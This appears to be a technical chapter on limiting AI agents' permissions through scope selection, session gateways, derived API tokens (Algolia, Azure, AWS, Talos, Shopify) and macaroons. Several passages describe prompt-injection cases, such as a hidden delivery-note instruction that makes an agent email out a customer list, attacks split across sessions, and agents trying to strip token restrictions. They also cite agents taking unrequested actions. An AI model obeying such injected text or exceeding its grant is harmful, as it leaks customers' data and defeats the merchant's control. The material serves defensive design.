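Few people will work through a vendor's scopes by hand for every task. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) computes which scopes a task needs, using the vendor's documentation, which lists the API methods each scope permits. It arranges the scopes in a hierarchy, placing one scope above another if it permits everything the other does and more.

The agent submits its plan as a list of API calls. MiniScope could simply take the narrowest scope for each call, but that doesn't always give the best combination, because several scopes may permit the same call. In Google Calendar this is true of 24 of the 37 methods. MiniScope instead solves an integer program:

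minimise Σ cost(v) · x(v), such that for every call in the plan, Σ x(v) ≥ 1 over the scopes v that permit it

Here x(v) is 1 if the agent gets scope v and 0 otherwise, and cost(v) is based on the number of methods the scope permits. The condition ensures that the chosen scopes cover every call. MiniScope then prompts the user to approve any scopes the agent doesn't already have. It also acts as a broker and checks each call against the approved scopes.

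The number of methods a scope allows is a crude measure of its danger. Suppose one scope lets its holder list and delete orders, while another lets its holder list orders and read five kinds of report. Counting methods gives them costs of 2 and 6, so the program picks the scope that allows deletion. Zhu and colleagues leave the choice of cost open, so a merchant could assign deletion a much higher cost.

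MiniScope was tested on ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom, with 32 to 247 methods each. A language model wrote the test requests. Some needed one method, others needed several in the same application, and 170 spanned three applications. Five language models were then given the same plans and table of scopes and asked to choose the smallest sufficient set of scopes.

The three proprietary models, GPT 5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, matched the computed answer 70–83% of the time, and two open models matched it 20–34% of the time. When the proprietary models erred, they usually granted too much. They seldom granted too little, except on multi-step Outlook tasks, where the scope names are misleading. `Mail.Read` looks like part of `Mail.ReadWrite` but isn't. On tasks across several applications, GPT 5's choices permitted 1.12 times as many methods as MiniScope's,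 and the open model Qwen3-30B's choices permitted 2.19 times as many.

These models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better. MiniScope gets a perfect score by definition, because its own answer is the standard for the comparison. It can still grant too much, because it takes the agent's plan as given and can't grant anything narrower than the vendor's scopes. It can also block a task when the agent changes its plan and the user doesn't approve the extra scope. Zhu and colleagues did not measure how often that happens to real users.

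Using their method, they found six configurations with excess permissions among the ChatGPT and Claude connectors they examined. One was ChatGPT's Gmail connector, which in late 2025 requested permissions covering 50 methods when its stated features needed 32. These permissions let it change and delete email, although the interface described it as read-only.

In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope prompted the user to confirm 18–60% of requests, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. A user who is prompted that often may stop reading the prompts.

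### Matching scopes to the meaning of a task

MiniScope can't check whether the agent's plan suits what the user asked for. In *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching*, El Helou, Troiani and colleagues (2025) try to check this at the authorization server, which issues tokens. A trusted proxy records the user's original words and passes them to the server. When the agent requests scopes, the server compares them with the task and grants only those that seem necessary.

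Researchers tested two ways to check whether the tool an agent requests suits its task. A similarity matcher has a language model describe the ideal tool for the task, then converts this description and those of the available tools into vectors, lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It approves the request if the requested tool is the closest match to the ideal one and close enough to it. A reasoning matcher has a language model judge directly whether the requested tool suits the task. Both used GPT-4o, an older model.

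El Helou and colleagues built a test set, ASTRA, from 12 MCP servers. It has 1,056 tasks for each number of tools, from one to three. They also used tasks from Toucan, a public collection. For each task, they simulated correct requests and an equal number of incorrect ones, mostly for other tools on the same server. The table shows the reasoning matcher's errors. The rates for wrong approvals are calculated from the accuracy and recall they report.

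| Tools needed | Needed tools refused, ASTRA | Unneeded tools approved, ASTRA | Needed tools refused, Toucan | Unneeded tools approved, Toucan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1% | about 7% | 0% | about 20% |
| Two | 18% | about 10% | 12% | about 24% |
| Three | 43% | about 13% | 14% | about 22% |

The similarity matcher worked only for single tools. It approved almost no wrong tools on ASTRA but refused 45% of the right ones.

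A task fails if the server refuses any tool it needs, so tasks that need more tools are more likely to fail. If each of three tools independently has a 57% chance of approval, all three would be approved only 19% of the time. When El Helou and colleagues combined the decisions for each task, the rate of wrongful refusal reached 78%. Toucan was easier because its tasks often read like lists of actions, whereas ASTRA's tasks leave the tools implicit, as people's requests often do.

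The tests chose the wrong requests at random, and an attacker would choose more carefully. The matchers also judge whole tools, so either could approve `list_orders` for the merchant's agent even if the agent is requesting orders from every shop. *Beyond OAuth* instead uses the text of the task to derive permissions for particular operations, including their values. It reports that its system, PAuth, admitted every harmless task and blocked every adversarial call on five test suites. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cautions that tasks can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt may ask for more than the user intended. It says studies of such systems should report false denials and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented.

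Some designs limit what a mistaken model can grant. CAPMAS, a 2026 proposal by Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, chooses scopes by meaning and uses macaroons, tokens that a holder can narrow but not widen. Zhou and Zhang observe that the cryptography stops later agents from expanding their permissions, but the original choice may still depend on a model. A scope granted by mistake at the start is therefore available to every later agent until somebody removes it. Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, limits the model's choice with a ceiling for each role and a list of forbidden combinations. If the ceiling for reporting agents is `orders:read`, a bad decision by the model could expose the wrong orders but couldn't lead to a refund.

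Training may also improve these choices. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) takes a model that delegates work to subagents and trains it to give each one fewer tools and files. In its case study, a dispute over a boundary change, the model assigned satellite images, survey data and a legal text to different analysts, each with its own permissions, and still completed the task.

### Harm from permitted actions

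An agent can misuse its permissions even if the permission list is perfect. This can happen without an attacker. Rashidi cites a study in which agents took harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1% under realistic prompts. When there is an attacker, the main danger is that several permitted actions combine to produce a result nobody would have permitted.

Suppose the merchant wants a second agent to warn shop 17's customers about late deliveries. It may read customer records and send email. If it could only read records, it would have no way to send them out. If it could only send email, it might annoy people but would have no records to leak. With both permissions, it can follow an instruction that a customer has hidden in a delivery note:

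1. The agent asks the platform for shop 17's customer list. The token allows this, and the platform returns the list.
2. The agent emails the list to the address in the note. The token allows email, and the mail service sends it.

Both services checked the token correctly, but neither saw the other request. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes a similar leak from a user's own computer. A user tired of permission prompts lets an agent send email with attachments so it can send a brochure. Later the agent finds a sensitive file in the home folder and emails it under the same permission.

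Limits on arguments help, and Niyikiza's draft lets a token include them. The merchant could allow email only to customers with late orders. But the attacker who wrote the delivery note may well be one of those customers, so the token would also have to restrict the content of the message. A system can also drop such limits before they reach the service that must enforce them. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user lets an agent send a specific summary to Alice, and the system turns this into a general credential for sending mail. The mail service can then validate the credential correctly and still deliver any message to any recipient.

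### Keeping a history of the session

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes judging each action in light of earlier ones. Every call passes through a gateway outside the model. The gateway sorts the call into an action type, such as reading or sending outside the company, and records the type for the rest of the session. The merchant lists the pairs of types that must not occur in the same session. In the example above, the gateway would record a read when the agent fetches the customer list, then refuse the email because reading and sending outside are a forbidden pair.

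The history covers all the agents in a session, so an agent can't avoid the rule by asking another to send the email. When one agent delegates to another, the gateway combines the permissions of the first, S₁, with those set for the second's role, S₂:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

R is the set of permitted resources, A is the set of action types, D is the set of data classes, and X is the set of forbidden pairs. The second agent keeps only the permissions that are in both sets, but it has to obey every prohibition that is in either.

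The gateway also keeps budgets for the depth of delegation, the total reach of the agents' actions, irreversible effects, the sensitivity of data, movement between domains and computing use. An agent can't raise these budgets, and what earlier agents have used counts against a new agent's budgets. If the budget allows two money transfers, the gateway refuses a third, even if each is small and permitted on its own.

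Muruaga proves that if every harmful outcome the policy prohibits requires both action types in at least one forbidden pair, then no sequence of actions that the gateway admits can produce any of those outcomes. This holds because by the time the agent attempts the second action of a pair, the first is in the history, so the gateway refuses.

The result depends on three assumptions:

- The list must be complete. On InjecAgent, a public set of attacks, the gateway blocked all 544 attempts to steal data. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list, 39.9% succeeded.
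- The gateway must decide on one action at a time. If one agent asks to read while another asks to send, and the gateway checks both against an empty history, both will pass.
- The list must stay fixed during the session. The user can make exceptions for a task that needs both actions of a pair, but only before the session starts.

The merchant needs one of those exceptions because the late-delivery agent has to read customer records and send email. If the merchant exempts that pair, the proof no longer covers the leak. Longer forbidden sequences allow no exceptions, but they would have to distinguish the leak from the agent's normal work, and action types are often too coarse for that. In another test set, Muruaga's classifier labelled two data-export tools as writing tools, and the attacks that used them got through.

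He also tested what happens if an attacker already controls the model. In 609 combinations of tasks and attacks from AgentDojo, a simulated set of office, banking, travel and chat tasks, he inserted the attacker's call after the agent's first legitimate one. The gateway cut the success rate of attempts to send data or money out from 75–100%, depending on the domain, to zero. It cut the success rate of destructive attacks from 38.6% to 4.0%, and that of attacks that changed records, such as calendar entries, from 90.5% to 12.1%. Most of the 18 attacks that still succeeded used the same type of action as the user's own task. On InjecAgent, 60.4% of attacks that needed only one harmful action got through, because they involved no pair of actions.

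The protection also stops agents from completing some of their users' tasks. When the gateway refused every action that needed approval, the completion rate for agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell by 13.9 percentage points across 949 combinations. On the banking tasks, it fell from 68.8% to 50.0%.

An attacker can also split the attack between sessions. If the agent saves customer data to its memory on Monday and sends it on Tuesday, neither session's history contains both steps. Muruaga tested this attack, and his gateway let it through. To close the gap, the gateway would have to keep track across sessions of where data came from.

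### When a person should approve an action

Muruaga reserves human approval for high-impact actions. The gateway adds up weighted scores for how irreversible an action is, how far its effects reach and how sensitive the data are. If the total exceeds a set threshold, the gateway requires a single-use approval token that expires and contains a hash of the exact action, target and parameters. If the merchant approves an email to one customer, the agent can't use that approval to email another. In the AgentDojo tests, simulated approvals reduced the drop in task completion from 13.9 to 8.6 points.

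The gateway's check works even if the model has been deceived, unlike telling the model to ask first, which the dimau thread recommended for Railway. But the check relies on the approver's attention, and a merchant who had to confirm 80 late-delivery emails one by one would pay little attention to the eightieth. Zhou and Zhang suggest grouping calls that carry out the same decision, and showing the user what extra access a request would give and whether a less intrusive option exists.

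To handle late deliveries, the merchant can let the agent read order numbers and delivery dates and return a list of late orders with their new dates. An ordinary program then checks the list, looks up the customers' addresses and sends a fixed apology. The agent needs neither customer records nor email, so the merchant never has to grant the forbidden combination of the two. A prompt injection could still make the agent report the wrong orders, and some customers would then get a mistaken apology.

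## Deriving a narrower token directly from a vendor key

Once the merchant has settled the permission list, the shortest way to turn it into a credential is to derive a token in one step from a key that the vendor already accepts. Some vendors let the customer's program compute the token without contacting them. Others run a server that takes the parent key, checks the request and returns a derived token. Either way, the vendor has to support the method.

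### How Algolia's secured keys work

Algolia hosts search indexes for websites and apps. Suppose the merchant keeps a copy of every shop's orders there, in an index called `orders`, and each record includes a shop number and a week. The agent could then get its data by searching this index.

Algolia's name for a derived token is a secured API key. According to Algolia's *Generate secured API key*, a program on the customer's server makes one in three steps:

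1. It writes the restrictions as a list of names and values, in the encoding that web addresses use.
2. It computes an HMAC tag over this list, with SHA-256 as the hash function and the parent key as the secret.
3. It joins the tag and the list, then writes the result in base64, an encoding that uses only letters, digits and a few symbols.

If K is the parent key, q is the list of restrictions and ‖ joins two strings, then

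token = base64(HMAC-SHA256(K, q) ‖ q)

To try this on the merchant's task, let K be `0123456789abcdef0123456789abcdef`, an illustrative value that nobody should use as a key. At noon UTC on 5 December, the merchant's program writes this q:

`filters=shop%3A17%20AND%20week%3A202648&restrictIndices=orders&validUntil=1796472900`

Here `%3A` stands for a colon and `%20` for a space. The filter admits only orders from shop 17 in the 48th week of 2026, which ran from 23 to 29 November. The second item restricts the token to the `orders` index, and the third makes it expire at 12:15. The HMAC calculation produces a tag of 64 hexadecimal digits. The program puts the tag in front of q, making 148 characters, which base64 encodes as 200. The agent uses the resulting string in place of an ordinary API key.

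Base64 doesn't hide a token's contents. The sample token in Algolia's *Create secured API key*, which covers an older version of the company's software, decodes to 64 digits, beginning `a823` and ending `a07e`, followed by `filters=_tags%3Auser_42`. The agent can decode its own token and read its limits, so the merchant shouldn't put anything private in a filter, such as a customer's email address. Algolia also warns that some networks may have trouble with keys longer than 500 characters, which leaves about 310 characters for the restrictions.

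### Why the agent can't edit its restrictions

If a prompt injection gets the agent to decode its token and change 17 to 18, the tag in front still matches the old list, so Algolia's server rejects the request. The agent would need K to compute the right tag, but K isn't in the token, and there is no known practical way to recover it from a tag. Deleting the filter or changing the expiry time fails for the same reason.

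Adding a restriction to a token fails too, so an agent can't narrow its own before passing it to a helper. Algolia doesn't accept one secured key as the parent of another either. Macaroons don't have this limitation.

The token doesn't identify its parent key. The server presumably finds it by computing the tag with each of the account's stored keys until one matches. Algolia allows up to 5,000 of these keys, and a modern processor can compute that many short tags in a few milliseconds. The server could also cache the match for later requests.

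To recompute tags for this check, the vendor has to store the parent key itself, or something equally useful for making tokens. A vendor that only looks up keys can instead store a hash of each one, so that a thief who copies the database gets no working keys.

When the tags match, the server applies the parent's limits as well as the token's. A secured key inherits its parent's rights and restrictions and can't override them, so if the parent can retrieve at most 1,000 records, the child can't retrieve more. The agent can also add a filter of its own to each search, and the server requires both filters to hold. For the merchant's agent, a search for shop 18 becomes

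`(shop:17 AND week:202648) AND (shop:18)`

which matches nothing. The brackets are essential. If the server simply joined the two filters as text, an agent could send `shop:17 OR shop:18` and might get orders that the token should have excluded. Algolia gives an example with the brackets in the right place.

Algolia requires the customer to include at least one restriction in a derived key, and returns a 403 error for requests made with a key that adds none. This is stricter than the subset rule, which permits a child key with exactly its parent's authority.

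### Choosing the parent key

The parent key has to be unguessable because every token lets its holder test guesses. The holder has both q and the tag, so it can compute HMAC-SHA256 with any candidate key and see whether the result matches. It can do this offline, where Algolia can't detect or slow the guessing. At a billion guesses a second, trying every key of eight lowercase letters would take less than four minutes. The parent key in Algolia's code samples has 32 hexadecimal digits. If a vendor picks all of them at random, trying every possibility at the same speed would take about 10²² years.

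The parent key also has to be secret, and a merchant could easily get this wrong. Every Algolia account comes with a search-only key that works on all its indexes. Algolia describes this key as safe to use in a website's public code and suggests it as a parent for narrower keys. That works for a product catalogue, but if the merchant's website publishes the key and the same account holds the `orders` index, any visitor, including the agent, can copy the key and search every shop's orders. The secured key would then restrict nobody. The merchant needs a separate, unpublished parent for `orders` and has to restrict the published key to the catalogue.

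A secured key also inherits all of its parent's rights, which in Algolia can include `search`, `addObject` and `deleteIndex`. The merchant can attach filters, search settings, a list of indexes, an expiry time, a network range and a user label, but none of these removes a right, so the merchant can't derive a search-only key from a parent that can delete records.

This helps explain why Algolia does not allow secured keys to be derived from its Admin key. The Admin key can create, change and delete other keys, according to Algolia's *What's the difference between the Admin API Key and the Write API*. Suppose an agent had a secured key derived from the Admin key and filtered to shop 17. The filter would apply to searches but not to requests for new keys, so the agent could request a key with no filter. The merchant therefore has to use the Admin key once to create a key that can only search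 `orders`, then derive agents' tokens from that key.

Algolia's *generate secured api key* warns against deriving keys in a web page, where users can edit the code and change the filters. An agent could do the same if the derivation ran in its own sandbox.

The merchant's limit of 20 requests can't go into the token, but Algolia lets a customer set an hourly limit on a parent key, which covers the keys derived from it. Algolia normally counts requests by network address, so two agents on one server would use up each other's allowance. A user label in each token makes Algolia count each agent's requests separately.

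### Shared access signatures on Azure

Microsoft uses a similar construction for Azure Storage, its cloud file store. A shared access signature (SAS) is a web address with restrictions and an HMAC tag at the end. Suppose the merchant exports each shop's orders to a new file every week. The address of shop 17's latest file could end with these fields, among others:

`sr=b&sp=r&se=2026-12-05T12:15:00Z&spr=https&sig=...`

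Microsoft's *Create a user delegation SAS* explains each field. The address covers a single file (`sr=b`), allows only reading (`sp=r`), expires at 12:15 (`se`) and works only over an encrypted connection (`spr`). If the merchant leaves out `spr`, Azure also accepts the signature over an unencrypted connection. The tag (`sig`) covers the file's path as well as the restrictions, so the agent can't reuse it for another shop's file.

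Unlike Algolia's derived keys, a SAS can use its `sp` field to leave out write or delete permission even when its parent has it, so Microsoft can allow a master key as the parent. In the oldest forms of SAS, the parent is the storage account's own key, and Microsoft's *Create a service SAS* notes that a program must have that key to sign with it.

Microsoft recommends a newer form that combines a server request with local derivation. The merchant's program signs in through Microsoft's identity service, Entra, and asks Azure for a user delegation key, which lasts up to seven days. The program can then use this key to make any number of signatures without contacting Azure again. It never needs the storage account's key, and anyone who steals the delegation key can use it for a week at most.

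Such a signature grants only the permissions that appear both in the signature and in the signer's own Azure role. If the merchant's program includes read and delete permissions in the signature but its role permits only reading, the agent can only read.

Every form of SAS puts the credential in a web address, so it can easily end up in logs and error messages. Anyone who copies it before 12:15 can download the file.

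### AWS signing keys

Amazon Web Services (AWS) also derives keys with HMAC, but for a different purpose. A customer's program signs each request instead of sending its secret key. AWS specifies four steps to get from the secret to a signing key. For requests to the storage service S3 in Ireland on 5 December 2026, they are:

```
DateKey    = HMAC("AWS4" + secret, "20261205")
RegionKey  = HMAC(DateKey, "eu-west-1")
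ServiceKey = HMAC(RegionKey, "s3")
SigningKey = HMAC(ServiceKey, "aws4_request")
```

The program uses the last key to compute an HMAC tag over the request details. AWS repeats the whole calculation from its own copy of the secret and compares the tags. Unlike an Algolia key, the secret never crosses the network.

In principle, the merchant could keep the secret in one program and give an agent only the signing key. The agent can't derive the secret from that key or use the key to sign requests for another date, region or service. But the key can sign any S3 request for that region and date that the secret could, including a deletion. AWS doesn't include the operation, file or customer in the derivation, so the key is much too broad for the merchant's task. It is better suited to limiting the damage if a server that signs requests leaks its key.

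A key's position in the chain determines how much it can do. A program that holds `RegionKey` can compute the signing key for any AWS service in Ireland that day, while one that holds `ServiceKey` can compute it for only one service.

A derived key isn't always narrower than its parent, as a newer AWS method called SigV4a shows. SigV4a turns the secret and its identifier into a pair of keys for digital signatures. The date, region and service appear only in the text that the program signs. Whoever holds the private key can therefore sign requests for any date, and for any region or service that accepts this method. The key pair lets AWS customers sign a request for several regions at once, but it makes a poor credential for an agent.

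### Minting tokens with Ory Talos

With server-side derivation, the server makes the tag instead of the customer. Ory Talos is an API key management service that a company offering an API can run to issue and check keys. Ory's *Derive tokens* describes a single request that takes a parent key and returns either a JWT or a macaroon.

If the merchant's commerce platform used Talos, the request for the agent's token could contain:

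`{"credential": "PARENT-KEY", "algorithm": "TOKEN_ALGORITHM_JWT", "ttl": "15m", "scopes": ["orders:read"], "audiences": ["orders-api"], "custom_claims": {"shop": 17, "week": 202648}}`

The `ttl` field sets the token's lifetime, and `audiences` names the services that should accept it. Before signing, Talos checks the request:

- The parent must be an active key that Talos issued or that the company imported. Talos refuses revoked, expired and unknown keys. It also refuses derived tokens, even when the requested child would be narrower.
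- The requested scopes must be a subset of the parent's. If the request includes a scope that the parent lacks, Talos returns a 403 error.
- The lifetime can't exceed the time the parent has left or the maximum that the company has configured. If the parent expires in ten minutes, a request for 15 fails, and Talos doesn't shorten it to ten.
- The request can't change protected fields. Talos copies the parent's owner, identifier, metadata, permitted network addresses and rate limit into the token.
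- Talos removes reserved names, such as `exp`, `aud` and `scope`, from the custom claims, so the caller can't use them to overwrite a standard field.
- The finished token can't exceed 8,192 bytes.

These checks enforce the subset rule for scopes and lifetime, but not for the shop and the week, which are custom claims. Like the `shop` claim in an ordinary JWT, custom claims restrict the agent only if the platform's orders service checks each request against them.

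Talos signs the token with its own key. It uses the parent key only to check that the caller is allowed to request a token, whereas Algolia uses the parent key as the secret to compute the tag. Talos can therefore store less about a parent key. For keys that a company imports from another system, Talos keeps only a hash, according to Ory's *Token format reference*.

The copied metadata needs some care because the agent can read whatever the merchant or the platform recorded about the parent key, such as an internal account number.

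Talos enforces the parent's rate limit with one counter for the parent and all its derived tokens, so the merchant can't use that limit to give this agent 20 requests and another agent 50. An agent that makes too many calls can also use up the limit for every other program that relies on the same parent.

### When a request leaves out the scopes

If the `scopes` field is missing, Talos gives the token all the parent's scopes. A token derived from the merchant's master key would then let an agent that should only summarise orders also issue refunds, though only for 15 minutes.

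Ory's command-line example creates a parent key with the scopes `read` and `write`, then derives a token with the custom claim `"role": "viewer"` without specifying scopes. The claim suggests read-only access, but the token also carries `write`, so a service that checks scopes and ignores the role would accept changes. The command's reference page, Ory's *talos keys derive-token*, lists options for the algorithm, claims and lifetime, but none for scopes. The example of the equivalent web request does limit the token to `read`.

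A related mistake would produce the same result without an error. A developer used to ordinary JWTs might write `"scope": "orders:read"` among the custom claims. Talos would remove it because the name is reserved. With no `scopes` field present, it would then copy all four of the master key's scopes into the token.

The reply from Talos lists the token's scopes. The merchant's program should compare this list with the intended one and discard the token if they differ. Starting from a parent that has only `orders:read` is even safer, because a forgotten field can't add any other scopes.

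The minting service also needs protection. Talos has an administrative interface for issuing, deriving and revoking keys. The interface has no built-in login, so Ory tells companies to put it behind a network boundary or a proxy that checks who is calling. An agent that could reach it could issue itself a new key with any scopes, without stealing the parent key. A company that runs agents and Talos on the same network has to block the agents' access to this interface.

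### Delegate tokens at Shopify

Shopify, a commerce platform, offers server-side derivation to app developers. When a merchant installs an app, Shopify gives the app an access token with the scopes the merchant approved for that shop. Shopify's *Delegate API access* explains that the app can then create narrower tokens for its own parts, such as an order-processing job that doesn't need to read products.

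The request is a mutation, the GraphQL term for an operation that changes something. An app that runs the merchant's agent could send this one, with the parent token in a header:

`delegateAccessTokenCreate(input: {delegateAccessScope: ["read_orders"], expiresIn: 900})`

The full mutation also lists the fields to return, including the new token and its actual lifetime. The lifetime is in seconds, so a value of 900 gives the agent 15 minutes.

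Shopify makes several of the same checks as Talos. An app can delegate only scopes that it already has, and the new token can't outlast its parent. The errors listed in Shopify (2024) include unknown scopes, a negative lifetime and a parent that is itself a delegate token. Because of this last restriction, an agent with a delegate token can't make a narrower one for a helper. The app has to do that with its own token.

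Shopify avoids the problem with missing scopes by requiring the field and rejecting an empty list, but the lifetime is optional. If the caller omits it, a delegate token expires with its parent, and the response in Shopify's example shows 86,400 seconds, or one day. The merchant's agent would keep its access for 96 times as long as it needs.

A delegate token can't enforce the other limits the merchant listed. The app can limit its scope and lifetime, and it works for only one shop because its parent does. But an agent with `read_orders` can still read orders from before last week and fields beyond the five it needs. The app could instead fetch the week's orders itself and pass only those to the agent, which would then need no token.

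Shopify also warns developers not to put delegate tokens in mobile or desktop apps, where users can extract them. A token held by an agent on a customer's laptop would have the same problem, and giving it a short lifetime would only shorten the exposure.

### Choosing between local and server-side derivation

The merchant has to use the method their vendor supports, and each one can express different parts of the permission list:

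| Limit | Algolia secured key | Azure SAS | Talos token | Shopify delegate token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading only | Only if the parent is read-only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shop 17 | Yes, by a filter | Yes, if each shop has its own file | Only if the orders service enforces the claim | Yes, through the parent |
| Last week | Yes, by a filter | Yes, if each week has its own file | Only if the orders service enforces the claim | No |
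| 20 requests | No, but the parent can have an hourly limit | No | No, but the token shares the parent's rate limit | No |
| 15 minutes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A vendor designing its own API can choose between local derivation and a minting service. Local derivation needs no network call, so a program can make thousands of tokens quickly, even when the vendor's minting service is down. Algolia suggests its locally derived secured keys to customers who need more than its limit of 5,000 ordinary keys. For one agent with a 15-minute task, an extra request to a minting service at the start makes little difference.

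That request gives the vendor a chance to catch mistakes. If the merchant asks for a scope that the parent lacks, Talos rejects the request before any agent starts work. Algolia's server isn't involved in the derivation, so it can reject a badly made key only when somebody uses it, and it can't detect a missing restriction. If the merchant forgets `restrictIndices`, the token works on every index the parent can search. Local derivation also relies on the merchant's clock, so if the clock runs an hour fast, a token meant to last 15 minutes lasts 75.

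The two forms expose the parent key in different places. To derive a token locally, the merchant's program needs the parent key but doesn't have to send it anywhere. With Talos and Shopify, the program sends the parent key over the network for every new token, so a proxy that logs whole requests could record it. The Talos command-line tool takes the parent key as an argument, and on many systems other programs can list the arguments of running commands. The merchant shouldn't run the tool on a machine where the agent could see that list.

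Server-side derivation can also keep the parent key away from the vendor's internal services. Ory describes a gateway that accepts the customer's long-lived key, exchanges it for a short-lived JWT and passes only the JWT to the services behind it. A breach of one of those services would then expose tokens that soon expire.

Nobody has a list of locally derived tokens unless the merchant keeps one. Algolia, for example, doesn't store secured keys or show them in its dashboard. The merchant's program can log each token's restrictions, the time and the agent, but that log won't include tokens made by someone who stole the parent key. A thief can make as many as they like, and the vendor sees nothing until a request arrives. A minting server handles every request for a token, so it can record who asked, when and for which scopes. The merchant should check that it does, because a server can sign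 a token without recording it.

This matters most when a parent key leaks. Deleting an Algolia parent key also disables the keys derived from it, but a Talos token keeps working until it expires.

A token's design determines who can check it. Algolia and Azure sign their tokens with HMAC, so only a service that has the signing secret can check them. Shopify's tokens are meant for Shopify's own APIs. Talos publishes its public keys, so any service can check its JWTs.

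Such a service also has to make the checks that Talos would otherwise make. It must reject tokens that have expired or name another audience, and enforce any limits on network addresses. It can't enforce the shared rate limit, because it doesn't see requests to other services. If the merchant's platform wants an outside analytics company to accept the agent's token, a signed JWT is still the safer choice.

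## Macaroons, tokens that any holder can narrow

An agent that holds an Algolia secured key or a Shopify delegate token can't narrow it for a helper. A macaroon is a bearer token that any holder can narrow without having the parent key or contacting the vendor. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduced it as an improvement on browser cookies. Each restriction in a macaroon, called a caveat, is a condition that must hold for the vendor to accept a request.

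### How the signatures chain together

The vendor starts with a secret root key K and an identifier id, a public string that tells the vendor which root key it used. The macaroon's first signature is

s₀ = HMAC(K, id)

Birgisson and colleagues call this a signature, although it is an HMAC tag and not a digital signature. To add a caveat c₁, the holder uses the current signature as the key for a new one:

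s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁)

The holder writes c₁ into the macaroon and replaces s₀ with s₁. A second caveat gives s₂ = HMAC(s₁, c₂), and so on. Algolia's construction requires the parent key to compute the tag, but the holder of a macaroon always has the key for the next step, because that key is the token's current signature. AWS chains its signing keys much like macaroons do, but it fixes the four steps in advance.

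Suppose the merchant's commerce platform issued macaroons. The merchant's software holds one with all the authority of the master key. It starts an orchestrating agent, which plans the work and hands parts of it to other agents. One of these, a sub-agent, fetches last week's orders. Each holder's copy is narrower than the one before:

| Holder | Caveats | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant's software | none | s₀ = HMAC(K, id) |
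| Orchestrating agent | `scope = orders:read` and `shop = 17` | s₂, after two more HMAC steps |
| Sub-agent | the same two, and `time < 12:15` | s₃ = HMAC(s₂, `time < 12:15`) |

The orchestrating agent could add the first two caveats itself, but it would need s₀ to do so, and with s₀ it could issue refunds. It is safer for the merchant's software to add them and pass on only s₂. The orchestrating agent can then add the sub-agent's time limit on its own.

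When the sub-agent sends a request with its macaroon, the platform checks it in four steps:

1. It reads the identifier and finds the root key K.
2. It computes HMAC(K, id), uses the result as the key for the first caveat, and continues through all three caveats.
3. It compares its final result with the signature on the macaroon and refuses the request if they differ.
4. It tests each caveat. The request must read orders, it must concern shop 17, and the platform's own clock must show a time before 12:15. If any test fails, the platform refuses.

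### A failed attempt to remove a caveat

By 12:20 the sub-agent's macaroon has expired. Suppose a prompt injection leads the sub-agent to delete the time limit and try again. It sends the identifier, the two remaining caveats and the only signature it has, s₃. The platform works through the two caveats and arrives at s₂, which doesn't match s₃, so it refuses the request.

The sub-agent would need s₂ to succeed. It holds the tag s₃ = HMAC(s₂, `time < 12:15`), but it can't recover the key s₂ from that tag. Changing 12:15 to 13:15 fails for the same reason, and so does deleting `shop = 17`.

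The sub-agent can add `time < 13:15` and compute a valid new signature, but this gains it nothing, because the old limit is still there and both must hold. If M is a macaroon and C(M) is the set of requests it permits, then adding a caveat c gives

C(M with c) = C(M) ∩ {requests that satisfy c}

An intersection is never larger than either of its parts, so the subset rule holds for every macaroon in the chain, and nobody has to compare a child's permissions with its parent's. This works only if the platform tests every caveat separately and requires all of them to pass. If the platform let a later time limit replace an earlier one, the sub-agent could extend its own access.

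As with any derived token, none of this helps if the sub-agent can read the orchestrating agent's wider copy.

### Asking a person to approve a refund

The platform can check the caveats above by itself. A third-party caveat requires proof from another service, and that proof is itself a macaroon, called a discharge macaroon. Birgisson and colleagues consider third-party caveats their main innovation.

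Suppose a second agent handles complaints for shop 17, and the merchant wants to approve every refund. The merchant runs a small approval service, which shares an encryption key A with the merchant's software. The software takes a copy of its macaroon and adds `scope = refunds:write` and `shop = 17`. Call the resulting signature s. The rest goes like this:

1. The software picks a random key r. It encrypts r with A, together with the instruction "ask the merchant before any refund". The result is the ticket. It also encrypts r with s, and the result is the challenge.
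2. It adds the ticket and the challenge to the macaroon as a caveat, along with the address of the approval service. The new signature is an HMAC of both under s. The agent receives this macaroon.
3. A customer wants $40 back for order 5012. The agent sends the ticket, the order number and the amount to the approval service.
4. The service decrypts the ticket, which gives it r and the instruction, and asks the merchant.
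5. The merchant agrees. The service makes a discharge macaroon with the ticket as its identifier and r as its root key. It adds the caveats `order = 5012`, `amount <= 40` and `time < 12:05`.
6. The agent replaces the discharge's signature with a hash of the signatures on both macaroons, then sends both with its refund request.
7. The platform recomputes the chain of the refund macaroon. On the way it arrives at s, which lets it decrypt the challenge and obtain r. With r it checks the discharge, then tests the caveats in both macaroons.

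The agent can't make its own discharge because it has neither A nor s, and so can't learn r. If it had added the caveat itself, it would have had s and could have learned r, so the merchant's software has to add the approval requirement before the agent receives the macaroon.

The platform never contacts the approval service and doesn't need to know who runs it. It also can't read the ticket, so without the limits in step 5, the agent could get approval for a $40 refund and then refund $400 on another order. Even with those limits, the agent could use the same discharge twice before 12:05, so the platform should refuse a second refund for the same order or keep a record of used discharges.

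The hash in step 6 ties the discharge to one macaroon. If the agent mistakenly sends its request to a fraudulent server, that server can't reuse the discharge with a macaroon of its own. The encryption also has to detect tampering, a requirement that Birgisson and colleagues credit to López-Alt's security proofs in *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (2013).

### Speed in 2014

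Birgisson and colleagues chose HMAC largely because it was fast. On their server, with a 2.33 GHz Intel Core 2 processor, one HMAC with SHA-256 took 2.8 microseconds, while a digital signature with a 1024-bit RSA key took 458. Making a new RSA key pair took 54,000 microseconds, so one processor core could make about 18 pairs a second. This was a major drawback for the public-key version of macaroons that they also outline, which needs a new key pair for each delegation.

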